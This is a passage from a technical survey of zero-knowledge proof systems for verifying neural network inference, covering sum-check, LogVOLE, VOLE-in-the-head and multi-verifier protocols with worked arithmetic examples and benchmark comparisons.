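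Lin and colleagues use sum-check instead of the encryption. Sum-check, which many succinct arguments use, replaces a claim about a long sum with a claim about one random point. For example, the inner product of (3, 2) and (5, 4) is 15 + 8 = 23. The prover treats each vector as a line whose values at 0 and 1 are its two entries, which gives 3 − X and 5 − X. Their product is 15 − 8X + X².

1. The prover commits to the three coefficients 15, −8 and 1.
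2. The parties check that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. This means checking that 2·15 − 8 + 1 = 23, which is only addition.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say 10. The polynomial equals 15 − 80 + 100 = 35 there.
4. The two lines equal −7 and −5 at that point, and their product is also 35. The parties need to check only this one multiplication.

To claim 24 instead of 23, a prover would need a different polynomial, which could agree with the true one at most at two of the 101 possible points. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

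For a whole circuit, the parties start at the output and work backwards. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer into claims about two points of the layer before it, and an extra step merges these into a single claim. The last claim concerns the witness, which the prover committed to at the start. Connecting a layer to an earlier layer of 2^k gates takes 7k + 1 committed numbers. For an earlier layer of about a billion gates, that is 211 numbers, or 1.6 KB. Sending one correction value per gate would take about 8 GB.

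Total communication grows with n + d·log S, where n is the length of the witness, d is the depth of the circuit and S is its number of gates. The n term is a problem for neural networks because the witness includes the weights, so the 61 GB of communication remains.

Non-linear layers also increase n, because the digits the prover supplies for them are part of the witness. In the lookup system of Hao and colleagues, a ReLU takes 24 committed values and 15 products. Sum-check could remove the products but not the committed values, which would reduce the traffic per ReLU from 312 bytes to about 192.

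Lin and colleagues estimate that their prover does up to about twice as much work as a gate-by-gate prover. Unlike Wolverine, which uses little memory, it needs memory proportional to the circuit's size because it must keep every layer's values until the backward pass reaches them.

The protocol also takes many more rounds. A network with a hundred layers of about a million gates each would need about 4,100 rounds, which adds about three and a half minutes of waiting if each round takes 50 milliseconds. Fiat–Shamir can remove the waiting because the verifier sends only random numbers.

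### Committed bits from a short seed

*Low-Bandwidth Mixed Arithmetic in VOLE-Based ZK from Low-Degree PRGs* (Agarwal, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reduces the communication of non-linear layers by sending less data for each committed bit. Committing to all 61 bits of a number separately in the 61-bit field takes 3,721 bits of communication, and the random masks that Mystique uses instead need cut-and-choose tests in large batches.

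The new method commits to a short random seed, bit by bit, and then stretches it into a long string of committed random bits without sending anything. It does the stretching with a pseudorandom generator simple enough for the parties to evaluate on committed values. In one version, each output bit depends on five seed bits, chosen by a public rule:

x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3 ⊕ ((x2 ⊕ x4) AND (x3 ⊕ x5))

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 when its two bits differ. For the seed bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the first three XOR to 0, both brackets equal 1, and the output is 1. In the large field, the parties write x ⊕ y as x + y − 2xy, which turns the whole formula into a polynomial of degree 3. QuickSilver's method for low-degree polynomials lets the prover prove its evaluation without committing to the intermediate results.

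A second generator has degree 11 but stretches much further, turning 1,024 seed bits into about a million. Committing to that seed in the 61-bit field takes about 8 KB, not counting the check that the seed is the same in both fields. Committing to the million bits one at a time would take 8 MB. The parties can keep 1,024 of the outputs as the next seed.

To commit to a chosen bit, the prover then sends one bit d, which is 1 if the random bit should be flipped and 0 otherwise. If the random bit is 1 and the prover needs 0, it sends d = 1, and both parties compute 1 + 1 − 2·1·1 = 0 on the committed value. Since d is public, this doesn't require multiplying two secrets.

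The same bits can truncate a fixed-point product. The prover commits to the product's bits, and the parties check that all the bits add up to the product and the upper bits add up to the truncated result. From this description, a truncation takes about 61 correction bits plus one 61-bit result, or about 15 bytes, while the range check of Hao and colleagues took about 160 bytes for a positive number.

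In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, fixed-point multiplication was 5 times as fast as with Baum and colleagues' conversions on a local network and 13 times as fast on a long-distance one, with a tenth of the traffic. For plain conversions, a batch of 1,024 ran two to three times as fast as before, while a batch of about a million took two to three times as long but sent about a tenth as much data. The International Association for Cryptologic Research gave Agarwal and colleagues' code its "Results Reproduced" badge.

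In principle, this method could also shrink the commitments to the weights. Committing to 8 billion 4-bit weights one bit at a time would take 4 GB instead of 61 GB. But every matrix product would then be a polynomial of degree at least 4 instead of 2, which would multiply the amount of arithmetic in the largest part of the network.

The method also adds the assumption that nobody can feasibly tell the generator's output from random bits. A verifier who could predict the output could recover activations from the correction bits.

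### Fewer multiplications for the prover

JesseQ reduces the number of field multiplications that QuickSilver's prover performs. This should reduce the proving time for matrix products and AND gates almost in proportion, because computation usually limits their speed more than the network does. For ordinary multiplication gates on a 100 Mbit/s connection, the network is the bottleneck, so a faster prover would save little time.

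### LogVOLE: committing to a digest

*LogVOLE* (Ng, Rindal and Shah, 2026) removes the correction values. Its protocol is a form of chosen-input VOLE, in which the verifier fixes Δ, the prover chooses the vector x, and the parties end up with m and k for that x. Earlier systems produced m and k from random correlations and one correction value per entry of x.

LogVOLE gives the verifier matching keys with less communication. The prover compresses x into a short digest, and the parties create a VOLE correlation for the digest. They then expand this correlation, step by step, into correlations for all of x.

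A simplified model of one expansion step, modulo 101, shows how this can work. It leaves out the noise and polynomials of a real protocol. The prover wants to commit to 3 and 5 under Δ = 7.

1. With the public multipliers 4 and 9, the prover computes the digest 4·3 + 9·5 = 57.
2. The verifier picks another secret, s = 10, and publishes two helper numbers, 4s + Δ = 47 and 9s = 90.
3. The parties make an ordinary correlation for the digest, with s in place of Δ. The prover holds 57 and 20, and the verifier holds 20 + 10·57 = 590, which is 85.
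4. The prover multiplies its values by the helper numbers and gets 47·3 + 90·5 = 591, which is 86. This equals s·57 + Δ·3.
5. The correlation for the digest lets the parties cancel s·57. The prover sets m = −(86 + 20), which is 96, and the verifier sets k = −85, which is 16.

The result is a correlation for the value 3, because 96 + 7·3 = 117, which is 16 modulo 101. The prover sent no correction value for the 3. Another pair of helper numbers, made with a different secret, gives a correlation for the 5.

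This saves nothing for two values, but each value can itself be the digest of two more. The parties can then expand one digest into two, four, eight and so on, and 33 doublings are enough for 8 billion weights. Every digest at the same level uses the same helper numbers, so the total needed depends on the number of levels, not the number of weights. LogVOLE's total communication grows with the square of the logarithm of the vector's length. Both parties still compute a number for every entry, so the verifier ends up with as many keys as before.

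Before LogVOLE, Abram, Malavolta and Roy built a more general protocol with messages this short in *Succinct Oblivious Tensor Evaluation and Applications* (2025). Its messages do not grow with the length of x. In *Succinct Line-Point Zero-Knowledge from Homomorphic Secret Sharing* (2025), Li and colleagues reduced the proof to about n^(2/3) elements for n inputs, but the prover's time grows as n^(4/3). Ignoring constants, that means 4 million elements and 16 trillion steps for 8 billion weights. Ng and colleagues describe their proof as the first practical VOLE-based proof for arbitrary circuits with communication this low.

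### What Ring-LWE assumes

In the toy example, the prover can work out the verifier's key by dividing 90 by 9 to get s = 10 and subtracting 40 from 47 to get Δ = 7. A real protocol prevents this by adding a small random error to each helper number.

The learning with errors (LWE) assumption is that someone who sees many public values a, together with a·s plus a small error for each, cannot feasibly tell the results from random numbers, let alone find s. Nearly every entry in LWE has a small error, whereas in LPN, which Wolverine uses, most entries have no error and a few have a large one. The LWE errors make the final correlations slightly wrong, and protocols of this kind usually remove the errors by rounding.

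Ring-LWE replaces single numbers with polynomials of n coefficients, so one multiplication handles n values at once. LogVOLE therefore needs only about |x|/n ring operations for a vector of length |x|. Ring-LWE is a stronger assumption than LWE, however, because an attacker might be able to exploit the structure of the polynomials.

In Wolverine and QuickSilver, a prover who breaks the LPN assumption still has to guess Δ to open a commitment to a different value. This is no longer true with a short digest, because there are far more possible weight vectors than short messages, so many vectors must produce the same message and therefore the same keys. In the toy example, the values 26 and 6 also give the digest 57, since 4·26 + 9·6 = 158, which is 57 modulo 101. A prover who knew this could open the first commitment to 26 instead of 3, without knowing Δ, by sending m = 36.

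Lattice protocols guard against this by accepting only small values, because finding two vectors of small values with the same digest is believed to be hard. The commitment is binding only if that problem is hard. For an audit, this dependence matters less than a threat to secrecy would, because the prover must find the second vector before the verifier checks the proof, and finding it later would not help.

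### Time and traffic

Ng and colleagues report that LogVOLE handles 12.9 million committed inputs per second and 9.0 million multiplication gates per second on a 16-core machine. QuickSilver reached 8.9 million gates per second with four threads, so LogVOLE uses about four times as many cores for the same speed. But QuickSilver needs about 550 Mbit/s to send its correction values that fast. On a 100 Mbit/s connection it slowed to 1.4 million gates per second, while LogVOLE sends so little data that the same connection should hardly slow it down.

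For a product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, LogVOLE took about 4 seconds on one thread and sent 226 KB. QuickSilver's inner-product method took 10 seconds and sent 25.2 MB, about 110 times as much. LogVOLE's shorter time must come from faster arithmetic or a newer machine, because QuickSilver spent less than half a second sending data. On a 10 Mbit/s connection, however, sending the data alone would take 20 seconds for QuickSilver and about 0.2 seconds for LogVOLE.

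At LogVOLE's input rate, the 8-billion-weight model would take about 10 minutes of computation on 16 cores. The older method sends 61 GB, which takes 8 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. It must also generate 8 billion random correlations, which takes 11 minutes on five threads at Wolverine's published rate, although the prover can send corrections at the same time. LogVOLE therefore saves little time on a fast connection, but more than an hour at 100 Mbit/s. If the matrix figure scales as the formula suggests, LogVOLE would also reduce the traffic from 61 GB to roughly half a megabyte.

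### Published parameters and a single message

LogVOLE also has a mode that works like public-key encryption. The verifier chooses Δ once and publishes reusable parameters, which, like the helper numbers above, contain Δ in disguised form. A prover who wants to commit to x sends one short message, and each side then computes its half of the correlations alone. If the multiplication check uses Fiat–Shamir, the prover can send the whole proof without exchanging setup messages with the verifier first. A regulator could publish one set of parameters and accept proofs from several model owners.

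Anyone can read the parameters and the message, but computing the keys k from them, which is necessary to check the proof, requires the secrets that the verifier kept when it made the parameters. Sharing those secrets with an outsider would not make the proof convincing to them, because anyone who holds the secrets can forge openings, as in the earlier VOLE-based proofs. The proof therefore still convinces only the holder of Δ, and making it publicly verifiable requires a different method, VOLE-in-the-head.

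Reusing the parameters also makes a leak of Δ more serious. A prover who learns Δ, by theft or by breaking Ring-LWE, can forge every later proof to the same verifier until the verifier publishes new parameters. Ng and colleagues give a separate extension that remains secure when one party deviates from the protocol. Its security proof treats the hash function as perfectly random.

*Pairing-based Succinct Half-Chosen VOLE* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) reduces what the prover sends even further, to three group elements (points on an elliptic curve) per online exchange. However, its reusable offline data grows with the length of x. At 32 bytes or more per group element, the offline data for 8 billion weights would be at least 256 GB, four times the size of the correction values it replaces. This makes the protocol a poor fit for weights, which the prover commits to only once per verifier, but it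 could suit activations, which change with every answer.

### From matrices to a whole network

No published proof of neural network inference appears to use LogVOLE. Ng and colleagues' matrix product is the closest test, but it covers only the linear part of a network.

The rest should benefit too, because most of the traffic in the lookup systems' non-linear layers is also correction values. Lu and colleagues' GPT-2 proof sent 2.24 GB in Qu and colleagues' test, and sending that much takes about 36 seconds at 500 Mbit/s. If all of it were 8-byte committed values, LogVOLE could commit to the roughly 280 million values in about 22 seconds on 16 cores. These are estimates from separate benchmarks. A real system would also have to commit in several stages, each with its own digest, because a lookup proof needs the verifier's random challenges after some commitments and before others.

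## VOLE-in-the-head and multi-verifier proofs: letting others check

A VOLE-based proof convinces only one verifier because that verifier alone holds Δ and the keys. VOLE-in-the-head, which Baum and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the prover make both halves of every correlation and finish its proof before anyone chooses Δ. The verifier then has nothing to keep secret, so anyone can check the proof. Multi-verifier proofs instead split a secret Δ among a fixed group of verifiers, so that no member knows it.

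### Making both halves of a correlation

In Wolverine, the verifier generates the tree of seeds and the prover learns every leaf but one. VOLE-in-the-head swaps these roles, and Δ determines which leaf stays hidden. The following example works modulo 101 and allows only four values of Δ, from 0 to 3.

1. The prover grows a tree with four leaves and expands them into the random-looking numbers 40, 25, 90 and 50. It sends a hash that commits it to all four leaves.
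2. It adds the four numbers to get x = 205, which is 3. It also multiplies each number by its position, adds the results and changes the sign, which gives m = −(0·40 + 1·25 + 2·90 + 3·50) = −355, or 49.
3. Using x and m, the prover sends its correction values and answers QuickSilver's check.
4. The verifier now picks Δ = 2 and announces it. The prover reveals every leaf except number 2.
5. The verifier multiplies each leaf by Δ minus its position and gets k = 2·40 + 1·25 − 1·50 = 55.

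The equation k = m + Δ·x holds, since 49 + 2·3 = 55. The verifier can compute k without leaf 2 because that leaf's multiplier is 2 − 2 = 0. It can't compute x because x is the sum of all four leaves.

In a real proof, each leaf expands into a string as long as the witness, so one tree supplies a correlation for every committed value. To reveal all leaves but one, the prover sends one seed per level of the tree and a hash of the hidden leaf. With 256 leaves and 128-bit security, this takes 160 bytes regardless of the network's size.

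The prover learns Δ in step 4, after its messages are fixed, so it can no longer use Δ to forge anything. This order works only if the verifier does not need its keys until the end. QuickSilver meets this condition because its verifier sends only a random challenge before using its keys in the final check.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Besides χ and Δ, the verifier sends one more random value, used to check that the correlations are consistent. It sends all three openly and none depends on a secret, so the protocol is public-coin. Fiat–Shamir can therefore replace them with hashes, the last of which gives Δ.

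A reader of the finished proof recomputes the hashes, checks the revealed seeds against the prover's first commitment, computes the keys and runs QuickSilver's check. This takes about as long as making the proof, because the reader has to expand nearly all the same leaves.

Unlike in QuickSilver's one-message mode, a cheating prover can now search for a favourable Δ as well as a favourable χ. For the Boolean version, Baum and colleagues prove that its chance of success is at most about four times the number of hashes it computes divided by 2^128, plus the chance of breaking the commitments. An attacker who computes 2^64 hashes would therefore succeed with probability at most about 2^−62 if the commitments hold. With a soundness error of 2^−40, which is enough against a live verifier, about a trillion hashes would produce a false proof. Public proofs therefore need the more demanding settings.

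A recording of a live session doesn't convince outsiders, since the verifier could have told the prover Δ in advance. The live protocol protects the weights only if the verifier picks its challenges at random. Baum and colleagues can remove this condition by having the verifier commit to its choices of Δ at the start, but the protocol is then no longer public-coin.

### Repetition over small fields

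The prover has to expand a leaf for every possible Δ, so with one tree Δ can take only a few hundred or a few thousand values. With 256 values, a cheating prover would guess Δ with probability 1/256, which is too high. For Boolean circuits, the prover therefore uses 16 trees, each with its own 8-bit key, and the parties combine the 16 keys into a 128-bit Δ.

Each tree produces different random bits, but the combined correlation needs the same bit in all 16. The prover sends 15 correction bits to make the other trees agree with the first, and one more to turn the random bit into the bit it is committing to. The consistency check compares random combinations of the values and catches a prover who leaves the trees in disagreement. Each committed bit therefore takes 16 bits of communication, compared with one in QuickSilver.

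Bigger trees reduce communication but require more computation. With 16 trees of 256 leaves, the prover generates 4,096 pseudorandom bits for every committed bit. With 2,048 leaves per tree, it needs only about 12 trees but generates about six times as many bits. Baum and colleagues measured this trade-off in FAEST, a digital signature scheme in which the signer proves knowledge of an AES encryption key. Going from 256 to 2,048 leaves reduced the signature from 6,583 to 5,559 bytes but raised the signing time from 2.3 to 11.1 milliseconds.

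They expect the prover to be at least as fast as QuickSilver's, because expanding seeds takes less computation than making correlations from the LPN assumption. However, they timed only signatures, whose circuits have just 200 quadratic constraints. Without LPN, the secrecy of the weights depends only on standard hash functions and pseudorandom generators. This matters for a public proof because anyone can store it and attack it later.

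### Codes for large fields

The same repetition would be wasteful in the 61-bit field, where 16 corrections take 122 bytes per value. Baum and colleagues instead use an error-correcting code. The prover groups its values into blocks and adds a few check values to each, so that any two distinct blocks differ in at least d positions. Each position has its own tree and its own small key. To change a block, a prover would have to guess at least d keys. With 256 possible keys per position, d = 16 reduces the chance of success to 2^−128.

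But values in the same block now have different keys, so the parties can't add them. To fix this, the prover makes a second set of random masks in the same way. After answering QuickSilver's check, the prover receives a large random number Δ′ and sends the keys that a QuickSilver verifier with that Δ′ would have held. The reader uses the trees to check these keys.

The prover therefore sends two field elements per value, one correction and one key. A public proof needs a smaller error, so the prover does this for two values of Δ′ and sends three elements. Baum and colleagues give these averages for circuits of about a million gates, with a 64-bit field in the last column:

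| Proof | Sent per AND gate | Sent per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| QuickSilver, one verifier | 1 bit | 1 element |
| VOLE-in-the-head, error 2^−40 | 5 bits | 2 elements |
| VOLE-in-the-head, error 2^−128 | 16 bits | 3 elements |
| Limbo, error 2^−128 | 42 bits | 40 elements |

In Limbo, an earlier publicly verifiable system, the prover simulates a computation among several parties and reveals the records of some of them.

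### A small network, worked through

A classifier for handwritten digits with 784 public inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 10 public outputs has 101,770 weights, counting the constant terms.

VOLE-in-the-head supports QuickSilver's quadratic checks, including inner products, so the prover doesn't have to commit to each multiplication. For each hidden neuron, the prover commits to the 61 bits of the linear result and to the output after truncation and ReLU. It can use quadratic equations to show that each bit is 0 or 1 and that the output is zero when the top bit is 1. This requires 62 committed values per neuron, or 7,936 for the layer, and brings the total to 109,706.

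At 8 bytes per element, QuickSilver sends about 0.88 MB for the first image, and a public proof takes about 2.6 MB. Fixed overhead would add somewhat more, since this network is much smaller than the circuits from which the averages were taken. Two values of Δ′ in the 61-bit field give an error of about 2^−120, which is not quite as low as 2^−128.

The gap widens with the second image. A QuickSilver verifier keeps its keys for the weights, so the prover sends only the 7,936 new values, or 63 KB. VOLE-in-the-head can't reuse a commitment, because once Δ is public the prover could open it to anything, and choosing a new Δ would reveal the hidden leaves and therefore the weights. The prover has to commit to all the weights again for every public proof, unless it combines many answers into one proof.

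| Communication | 1 image | 1,000 images, proved separately | 1,000 images, proved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickSilver, one verifier | 0.88 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB |
| VOLE-in-the-head, public | 2.6 MB | 2.6 GB | 193 MB |

Each public proof must also show that the newly committed weights match the ones the provider published, which these figures leave out.

For a large layer, the weights account for almost all of the proof's size. The weights of the 4,096 × 4,096 layer in the QuickSilver example would take about 400 MB in every public proof, instead of about 130 MB once per verifier. Scaling up Lu and colleagues' 2.24 GB proof for GPT-2 by the same factor gives about 6.7 GB per public proof, compared with 101 KB for Qu and colleagues' succinct argument.

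Memory is another limit. Escudero, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dishonest Majority Multi-Verifier Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Any Constant Fraction of Corrupted Verifiers* that VOLE-in-the-head, unlike QuickSilver, needs memory proportional to the size of the circuit.

### Splitting the key among a group

Escudero and colleagues address the case where a prover wants to convince a known group, such as several regulators, without making a public proof. Each verifier picks its own share of the global key Δ, which is the sum of the shares. For every random committed value u, the verifiers hold shares of u and of u·Δ. They get the shares of u·Δ by making VOLE correlations pairwise with each other. The prover knows every share of u but nothing about Δ.

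For example, modulo 101, two verifiers hold key shares of 2 and 5, so Δ = 7. Their shares of u are 40 and 64, which add up to 3, and their shares of u·Δ = 21 are 90 and 32. To commit to 45, the prover sends the correction 42, as in the single-verifier case. One verifier adds 42 to its share of u, so the shares now add up to 45. Each verifier also adds 42 times its key share to its share of the product, which gives 90 + 84 = 73 and 32 + 210 = 40. These add up to 12, which is 45·7 modulo 101.

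The prover packs several corrections into one polynomial, because sending every correction to every verifier would take as much traffic as running a separate proof for each verifier. For example, the corrections 42 and 10 are the values at 0 and 1 of the line 42 − 32X. Four verifiers receive the line's values at 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 79, 47, 15 and 84 modulo 101. Each verifier can turn its number into a share of each correction, so the prover sends four numbers instead of eight.

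The polynomial can hold as many corrections as there are honest verifiers, because the honest verifiers' points are then enough to determine it and dishonest verifiers can't change it. If a fraction ε of the group is honest, the prover sends the group a total of 1/ε field elements per multiplication. With 32 verifiers, 8 of them honest, the total is 4 elements, compared with 32 if the prover gave each verifier a separate proof.

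To check the multiplications, the parties combine them into one long inner product and shorten it step by step with the prover's help until a single multiplication is left. The prover uses Fiat–Shamir to send its whole proof without waiting for challenges. The verifiers then need two or three rounds of messages among themselves, and these messages are small compared with the circuit.

### What the group has to assume

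The protocol works for any fixed fraction of honest verifiers, even if the prover colludes with all the others. Earlier protocols required an honest majority, assumed that the prover did not collude with any verifier, or needed only one honest verifier but used much more communication.

The group must choose the fraction in advance, and it affects secrecy as well as soundness. The verifiers jointly hold shares of every weight and activation. In the group of 32, up to 24 verifiers can pool their shares and learn nothing, but 25 would begin to learn relations between the secret values, and all 32 could reconstruct every weight. Separate QuickSilver proofs avoid this weakness because they hide the weights even if the verifiers pool their records. Each verifier can also trust its own result without relying on the others.

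A dishonest verifier can also block a true proof, because the honest verifiers stop if the messages they compare don't match. Nobody outside the group can check the result.

### Cost per gate

In Escudero and colleagues' tests, a billion multiplications in a 59-bit field ran at 1.47 million gates per second with 64 verifiers, half of them honest, over a 1 Gbit/s network. With a quarter honest, the rate was 0.88 million. The rate depended on the honest fraction but hardly on the number of verifiers. At 100 Mbit/s, the rate with 32 verifiers was only 0.18 million gates per second.

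They also compared the protocol with running QuickSilver once for each of 25 verifiers. If 24 of the 32 verifiers are corrupt, 25 is the smallest number that must include an honest one. For two secret 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with a public product, the group protocol took 1,340 seconds and the 25 runs took 5,820. The group protocol also sent less than a sixth as much data.

However, this comparison uses QuickSilver's gate-by-gate mode. QuickSilver's inner-product method proved a product of this size in 10 seconds, so 25 runs would take about 250 seconds, less than a fifth of the group protocol's time. The group protocol could probably be sped up in the same way, since its final check works on inner products, but Escudero and colleagues tested only the version that commits to every multiplication. On the published figures, separate proofs are therefore faster for matrix-heavy networks.

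The group protocol has a clearer traffic advantage for values that the prover must commit to anyway. If all 2.24 GB of the GPT-2 proof were such values, a group of 32 with a quarter honest would receive about 9 GB in total, or 280 MB each. Separate proofs for all 32 would total 72 GB. The provider would upload a public proof of 6.7 GB only once, but each verifier would have to download all of it.

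In *Efficient 1-Round MVZK for Dishonest Majority with Superior Online Overhead*, Duan, Yi and Chen (2026) give a protocol that needs only one honest verifier and, after setup, a single message from the prover. They report 9 times faster proving and 47 times faster verification than an earlier one-message protocol. Their test circuit had 10,000 AND gates, enough for only about 33 ReLUs at Mystique's rate of 300 gates each.

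### Where these methods are in use

As of December 2026, no published proof of neural network inference appears to use VOLE-in-the-head or a multi-verifier protocol. Much of the work on VOLE-in-the-head has gone into signatures, which have tiny witnesses. Huth and Joux (2025), for example, published code for a scheme that links the seed trees across repetitions. Identity checks are another use. According to human.tech's *vole based zk*, people can use the company's system to prove facts about a passport within seconds in a phone browser, without sending the document to a server.

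Recent public proofs for neural networks are succinct arguments. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of a DeepSeek model whose proofs have constant size, and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs for whole language models from reusable parts, one for each type of operation. Proof size probably explains much of this preference, since a VOLE-in-the-head proof must include a commitment to every weight.

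## Why the prover is fast, and whether it still leads

In 2021, QuickSilver proved a large matrix product about 35 times as fast as Virgo, the faster of the two succinct arguments in the same test. That speed was the main reason to accept long messages and a single verifier. But by 2025 a succinct argument was faster than a leading VOLE-based system on GPT-2, and in 2026 succinct provers handled models far larger than any that VOLE-based systems appear to have attempted.

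### What the prover does for each gate

For one multiplication in the 61-bit field, QuickSilver's prover computes x·y for the correction value and m_x·m_y, x·m_y and y·m_x for the check. It then multiplies the check's two results, A0 and A1, by the gate's random coefficient. This makes six field multiplications, or seven if the coefficients are powers of χ and the prover has to compute the next power. The verifier does about half as many, since it only computes k_x·k_y and k_z·Δ and multiplies their difference by the coefficient. For an AND gate, x and y are bits, so the prover needs no field multiplications for the three products that involve them. That leaves four multiplications in the 128-bit field, including the one for the next power of χ, as in *JesseQ*.

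These multiplications take up little of the total time. Yang and colleagues tested an inner product of 100 million terms, where the prover does three multiplications per term and the verifier one. The proof took 0.7 seconds, or about 7 nanoseconds per term. Committing to the two vectors beforehand took 39.2 seconds, or about 196 nanoseconds per number. Sending each number's 61-bit correction over the test's 500 Mbit/s network takes 122 of those nanoseconds, and making the random correlation probably takes most of the rest.

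The two rates account for about 8 of the 10 seconds QuickSilver takes for a product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The check covers about 1.07 billion terms, which take 7.5 seconds at 7 nanoseconds each, and committing to the matrices takes about half a second.

The network matters more when the network inference is proved gate by gate. One thread with unlimited bandwidth needs about 208 nanoseconds per multiplication. At 100 Mbit/s, sending the correction value takes another 610 nanoseconds, for a total that matches the measured rate of 1.2 million gates per second. The software seems to alternate between computing and sending, so a faster connection helps even when the existing one isn't fully used. On one thread, Yang and colleagues reached full speed only at 2 Gbit/s.

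### What a succinct prover does instead

A succinct prover also commits to the values in its computation, called the trace. Its commitment has to be short and work for any verifier, so it can't rely on a secret key held by one verifier. Committing to each value therefore takes more work.

One way to commit to values uses elliptic curves. The prover multiplies a fixed point on the curve by each value and adds up the results, so a single point represents a long list of values. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses this method to prove a language model's inference one layer at a time on a CPU. With 128 numbers representing each token, the trace for the attention part of a layer has about 2.1 million (2^21) rows, and the proof takes 92.9 seconds. That is about 44 microseconds per row, more than 200 times as long as a VOLE-based prover takes to commit to a number. A row can hold several values, so the gap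 per value is smaller.

The other common method uses hashes. The prover treats the trace as points on a polynomial and uses a fast Fourier transform to evaluate the polynomial at several times as many points. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this on the hashes until a single hash commits it to all the values. For a billion values and four times as many points, the transforms take roughly 60 to 80 field multiplications per value, not counting the hashing. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes FlashProve as a hash-based system. Unlike elliptic curves, hashes are thought to be secure against quantum computers.

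Succinct provers have become faster mainly by committing to fewer values. An earlier version of the system in Song committed to 2.36 billion extra values to prove its table lookups. The newer version replaces these with a protocol based on sum-check. On one graphics processor, a lookup proof with 16.8 million entries took 2.04 seconds and was 30 KB in size.

A succinct prover's memory use is harder to reduce. The prover typically commits to the whole trace, receives a challenge and then needs the trace again to answer it, so it must either store the trace or recompute it. A VOLE-based prover can check one batch of gates, discard it and continue. Yang and colleagues mention one exception among succinct arguments, called recursion, in which the prover splits the computation and proves that the proofs of the pieces are valid. At the time, this was orders of magnitude slower than the best succinct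 provers that kept the whole trace in memory.

### The matrix test of 2021

Virgo used 148 GB of memory for the 1,024 × 1,024 matrix product, or about 138 bytes for each of the 1.07 billion multiplications. Spartan, another succinct argument, crashed after using 600 GB, so Yang and colleagues extrapolated from a smaller problem that it would take at least 5,000 seconds, compared with 357 for Virgo and 10 for QuickSilver.

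The succinct proofs were much shorter, at most 100 KB for Spartan and 221 KB for Virgo. Even so, QuickSilver would have finished before Virgo on any connection faster than about 0.6 Mbit/s.

QuickSilver was faster than Virgo almost entirely because it did not commit to the billion intermediate products. Its gate-by-gate proof, which did commit to them, took only 11% less time than Virgo's.

Virgo could have avoided most of that work too. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a sum-check technique from 2013 would speed up systems like it, and they expected the resulting time to be the same order of magnitude as QuickSilver's. They had found no zero-knowledge proof that used the technique.

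### One inner product instead of a million

Justin Thaler's 2013 technique replaces all the inner products in a matrix product with a single inner product. Suppose the prover claims that, modulo 101, multiplying the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (1, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 1) and (4, 6) gives the matrix with rows (23, 15) and (21, 25).

1. After the prover has fixed the matrices, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 10 and 3. The first gives the row weights 1 − 10 = −9 and 10. The second gives the column weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3.
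2. The prover combines the rows of the first matrix using the row weights: −9·(3, 2) + 10·(1, 4) = (−17, 22).
3. It combines the columns of the second matrix using the column weights: −2·(5, 4) + 3·(1, 6) = (−7, 10).
4. The inner product of the two results is 119 + 220 = 339, or 36 modulo 101.
5. Adding up the four entries of the claimed product, each multiplied by its row weight and its column weight, gives 414 − 405 − 420 + 750 = 339 as well.

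If the prover had claimed 24 instead of 23, the last sum would be 357, or 54 modulo 101. The parties then use sum-check on the single inner product that remains.

For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the standard way of combining rows and columns takes about 4 million field multiplications in total. QuickSilver's inner-product check requires about 3.2 billion by the prover alone. The succinct prover must still commit to the matrices, but in a neural network it can commit to the weights once and reuse them.

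Qu and colleagues built this technique into zkGPT and made it faster. Weights in a quantized network are small integers, so the prover can compute the possible products in advance and look them up. It can also skip the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. These changes leave about one addition per matrix entry, and Qu and colleagues estimate that they make the matrix protocol nearly ten times as fast.

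A VOLE-based prover can use the same idea. The parties can combine committed values using public weights without communicating, so once the verifier sends its two random numbers, both sides can combine the rows and columns themselves. QuickSilver then has to check only one inner product of 1,024 terms. At the rates above, the 10-second proof would take about half a second, nearly all of it spent committing to the matrices.

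The prover's m values and the verifier's keys are random 61-bit numbers even when the weights are tiny, so the parties can't use the shortcuts for small numbers. With a single input vector, combining the rows of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications, as many as the verifier would do without combining them. The saving grows with the number of inputs in a proof.

### What the verifier does

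A VOLE-based verifier has to process the whole computation using its keys. In the two published GPT-2 runs of Lu and colleagues' system, the verifier's computation took between a fifth and a third as long as the prover's.

Most succinct verifiers do much less work. zkCNN, a 2021 system built on sum-check, proved an inference by the image classifier VGG16 in under two minutes, and its 341 KB proof took 59.3 milliseconds to verify. FlashProve's 17-second check uses 24 processor threads, but Help Net Security reports that a single thread takes about 21 seconds, so an ordinary laptop could probably do the check in reasonable time.

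A short proof can still be slow to check. In Wang's system, proofs for the attention part of a layer stay under 6 KB, but verifying them takes 13 milliseconds with 16 numbers per token and 3.4 seconds with 256. Verifying the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, takes about 22 milliseconds at every size Wang tested.

For Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model in FlashProve's tests, a VOLE-based verifier would store about 3 TB of keys between answers. Sending the matching correction values would take almost seven hours at 1 Gbit/s. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's prover commits to the weights in about 39 minutes, and each client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment. The commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider must make a new one.

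### GPT-2 on the same server

Qu and colleagues compared zkGPT with Lu and colleagues' VOLE-based system on a complete language model, running both on the same server. zkGPT took about 22 seconds and was 5.1 times as fast as the VOLE-based system. It was also 185 times as fast as ZKML, the succinct system that Lu and colleagues had beaten in 2024, so ZKML's time works out to about 68 minutes.

Since three people worked on both zkGPT and Lu and colleagues' system, the result doesn't look like a comparison against a badly run competitor.

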